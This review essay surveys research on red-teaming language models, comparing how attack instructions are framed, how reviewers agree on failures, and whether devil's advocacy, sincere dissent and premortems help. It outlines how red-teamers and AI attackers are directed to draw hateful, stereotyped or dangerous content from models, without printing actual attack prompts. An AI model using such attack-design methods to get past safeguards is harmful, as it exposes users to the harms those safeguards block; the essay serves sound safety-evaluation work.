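*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic asked 324 American crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and left them largely free to choose how. They made 38,961 attacks, but roughly 50 people made about 80% of them. Some crowdworkers, who were paid by the task, reused a template that asked for insulting terms for one thing after another. Nobody tried to make the models write harmful code, although the models had learned some Python. The researchers had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity but were unsure whether they had struck the right balance.

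*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, took the opposite approach. Software filled in a template to produce separate instructions for each attack, specifying which rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group. The red-teamer chose the topic. For example, a red-teamer might have to draw out a stereotype about Black women with a mild approach while posing as a user looking for information. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way.

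The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. Using random combinations also let them see that the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-white women, although neither race nor gender made a significant difference alone. An open exercise might not have produced enough attacks on each combination to show this.

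To compare coverage, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's exercise, a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that users of a real system had flagged. Software mapped the conversations by similarity and sorted them into 20 themes. The researchers concluded that open instructions had not given broader coverage than structured ones. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

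| Conversations | Three most common themes | Share in those themes |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Bias about gender and race, racism, medical topics | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts, creative or sexual writing, crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training, personal data, passwords | 43% |
| Flagged by users | Advice, software and images, refusals | 55% |

STAR's coverage was no broader by this rough measure either. Its instructions moved the search to the intended targets, which is useful to a company that knows which risks it is worried about. The researchers judged coverage largely by looking at the map, and they acknowledge comparing existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment. The exercises used different models and different people, so we can't tell how much the instructions mattered.

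All three exercises largely missed failures involving software and images, which users had noticed. These accounted for 426 of the 3,165 flagged conversations, compared with none in STAR, one in Anthropic's exercise and 11 at DEF CON. STAR's participants could not upload files, which may explain part of the gap. But a set of parameters, like a checklist, also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. A company could add parameters based on users' complaints and keep some sessions open-ended. Weidinger and colleagues also suggest that specialists treat the parameters as starting points, since strict instructions may stop them from using what they know.

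### How wording changes the attacks

Red-teaming exercises with the same aim can give participants very different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identifies 13 ways the instructions varied, including their length and whether they defined harm.

They then took instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers and had an AI model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. The same model used each of the 45 versions to write 100 attacks, which an automated procedure refined against five target models. Another AI judged the results. Removing failed runs left 20,812 attacks.

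| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Without examples, with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm, with one | 18.7%, 15.1% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Broad harm, narrower harm, one specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with the broadest instructions to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% with the most specific. Naming a specific physical harm, such as making the poison ricin, may have triggered the targets' safeguards.

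The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the number of attacks suggests. Examples and definitions varied only between the five original texts, not within them, so some other difference between those texts could explain the results. A higher success rate also doesn't mean that attackers searched more broadly. Examples could help them succeed repeatedly with one kind of attack while drawing their attention away from others.

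It is also unclear whether people would respond the same way. A person can get bored, ask the organiser what an instruction means or draw on personal experience. They might also disguise a request for a poison without being told to. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace research with people. The best evidence in this area of how wording affects people comes from code review, where a few sentences asking for a security review tripled the share of people who found a planted flaw.

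The simulations show that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions used. If a company rewrites its instructions between two versions of a model, a fall in successful attacks may have nothing to do with the model. The result for definitions also suggests that judges and red-teamers have conflicting needs. Judges need a definition of harm to apply the same standard, but red-teamers may find more without one. Giving the definition only to the judges might solve this, although red-teamers who don't know what counts as harm could waste time on irrelevant attacks.

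### Agreement on what counts as a failure

Low agreement among reviewers was a problem in red-teaming from the start. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attack's success on a five-point scale. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 when the researchers included the attackers' own ratings. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and they doubted whether crowdworkers could tell if instructions for making a bomb or a drug would work.

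Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), an attack counted as successful if the model complied with its intent. Two people and an AI judge reached a kappa of 0.96 on a sample from the United States and 0.65 on one from India. One of the two human reviewers for the Indian sample was much stricter than the other, who agreed perfectly with the AI. When a score of 3 was enough to count as a success, instead of 4, kappa rose to 0.985, so the reviewers seem to have ranked the responses similarly but set different thresholds for success. Practising on borderline examples might fix this more cheaply than adding reviewers.

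A reviewer can also label consistently without agreeing with an automated grader. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses to attacks without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were difficult cases on which the grader had given conflicting verdicts or none. When the person labelled 124 of the responses again, 93% of the labels were the same. But on the 341 responses where the grader's five attempts had split, the person agreed with its overall verdict no more often than chance would predict. With only one human reviewer and no known correct answers, the comparison can't show whether the person or the grader was right.

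Disagreement over a few responses can change the conclusion. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on 1,040 responses from two models, all eight agreed on 928. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks. One judge found more than twice as many successes against the first model as against the second, and another found the reverse, while the human labels showed little difference between the models. A company could have people review the disputed responses, plus a random sample of the rest to catch some of the mistakes that all the judges share.

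### Matching reviewers and settling disputes

STAR changed who judged the attacks as well as how people made them. Doctors and other medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the reviewers normally belonged to the group under attack. STAR argues that these reviewers know the stereotypes better and that their view should carry more weight.

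To test this matching, they also collected ratings from people outside the group. Members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which fits better with the results for each rule. The real gap therefore seems to be about six or seven percentage points, not 15. The gap was clear for hate speech (50% compared with about 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% compared with 41%).

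Weidinger and colleagues call the matched ratings more sensitive. The higher rate of flagging could reflect a lower threshold for objecting, but their examples suggest that the two groups also objected to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. There are no agreed answers to check either group against. The case for matching depends partly on the view that people who would suffer a harm should help define it.

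Matching red-teamers to the group they targeted made no clear difference to how often they found failures. Red-teamers who targeted their own group got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for others.

STAR also included a procedure for disputes. Two reviewers separately rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third reviewer, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. This procedure keeps the first two judgements independent and lets the arbitrator consider arguments that a vote would leave out.

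The reviewers' explanations showed that they disagreed for different reasons. Some thought a story containing a stereotype promoted it, while others thought the story only described it. They also disagreed about whether the model was at fault when an attacker had tricked it. A company can settle some of these disagreements by rewriting the rule. Others reflect differences in values, which a single majority verdict would hide.

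It is less clear that arbitration makes verdicts more reliable. Krippendorff's alpha across reviewers was only 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 on whether the rule was broken or not. The researchers did not compare results with and without arbitration, and their evidence that arbitrators reasoned well comes from reading the arbitrators' explanations. The rule for calling an arbitrator also misses some disagreements. If one reviewer chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably didn't", their verdicts differ but their ratings are only one point apart, so nobody arbitrates. A company that needs a yes-or-no answer should send those cases to an arbitrator too.

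All this takes time. STAR's participants spent 1,622 hours judging, slightly more than the 1,614 hours they spent attacking.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissent

Red-teaming borrows from the contrarian techniques of intelligence analysis. A devil's advocate might argue that a model that passed its tests is still dangerous, or that an apparent failure is harmless. This can raise more objections without improving decisions, so it matters whether an experiment measured the number of objections or the quality of decisions.

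The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether dissenters need to believe their own objections. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case, with everyone else's arguments scripted. One apparent member of the group agreed with the rest, sincerely disagreed, or disagreed because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere and role-played dissenters made identical arguments, but the role-play mostly prompted people to think of reasons for their original view. In a follow-up, people came up with more and better solutions after sincere dissent than after any of three versions of devil's advocacy. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that sincere dissent works better because it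 stimulates people's own thinking and because nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) similarly reports that, in an experiment with 201 managers and employees, real disagreement within three-person groups did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. A more balanced search does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

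In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), students in 135 groups of three chose one of four pilots for an airline. In most groups, each member knew only some of the facts, and the best candidate looked worse than the others until the group combined what its members knew. When everyone initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose correctly. When members disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, 26% did. When members disagreed and one of them preferred the best candidate, 62% did. Groups that initially disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned more of the available facts.

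The researchers designed the task so that most people would start out wrong, which made dissent unusually likely to help. Reviewers of a red-team conversation can all read the same text, so they have fewer facts to pool. The result is more relevant when the reviewers have different expertise.

Devil's advocacy can still be better than nothing. In an experiment on the same kind of problem, *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but had more personal conflict. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that includes a systematic review, found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. It found the same for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which has done poorly in experiments on accuracy, so the review's standard of evidence may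 have been lenient.

Sincere dissent also has drawbacks. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles, concluded that disagreement about strategy among top managers damages their relationships, disrupts the exchange of information and worsens their firms' results. Executives have to work together for years and may be defending their own departments, whereas two reviewers who disagree about a chatbot's answer have less at stake. A failing strategy may also cause managers to disagree, so dissent may not explain all of the poor results.

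A company can't order people to disagree sincerely, but it can find reviewers who already disagree by collecting separate verdicts first, and then bring them together. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed their groups in much the same way, asking people for their preferences before the discussion. If every reviewer agrees that a model is safe, assigning a devil's advocate is a reasonable second choice.

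### Premortems

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has failed. A red team could assume that a chatbot has helped someone commit fraud and list the ways it might have happened. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends premortems partly because they make it safer for people to voice doubts.

The most widely quoted evidence for the premortem is weaker than it sounds. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the 1989 experiment behind this figure produced about 30% more reasons, but the experiment did not assess the quality of those reasons.

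In a later experiment, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for an influenza lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful only if the plan is worse than people think. Across the four studies in *Problems with Premortems* (2021), with 2,345 participants, people who did a premortem were also less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control and were no more likely to act to improve their results. Developers who imagine their own model failing might similarly blame malicious users and overlook weaknesses they could fix.

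*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) provides the best evidence that premortems help people find real problems. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes for either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. An expert panel found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify serious problems that people had missed in the real project. The experiment had at most 25 teams, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

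*Improving Planning*, a master's thesis, adds some evidence about performance. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method, and took no longer. In two further experiments comparing premortems with imagining the worst case, premortems produced more reasons for failure in one but not the other.

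Premortems work better for finding failures than for judging them. A red-teamer who thinks of an unlikely attack can usually try it within minutes, so a poor idea wastes little time. But when reviewers imagine how an answer might cause harm, they can nearly always think of something, and could end up counting harmless answers as failures.

The table brings these procedures together.

| Procedure | Task it suits | Evidence | From red-teaming itself? |
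|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with set parameters | Finding failures in chosen areas | Even spread across targets, but no controlled comparison with open instructions | Yes |
| Examples in the instructions | Finding failures | More successful attacks, with unknown effects on breadth | Yes, but with AI attackers |
| Reviewers from the affected group | Judging hate speech | More flagged, with no agreed answers to check against | Yes |
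| Written reasons and an arbitrator | Judging disputed cases | Reveals unclear rules, but nobody has shown that verdicts improve | Yes |
| Discussion among people who sincerely disagree | Judging cases that need different expertise | More correct group decisions in one experiment, but harm among top managers | No |
| Devil's advocate | Judging when everyone agrees | Better decisions than free discussion, but more conflict | No |
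| Premortem | Finding failures | More good risks identified in one experiment, with mixed results elsewhere | No |
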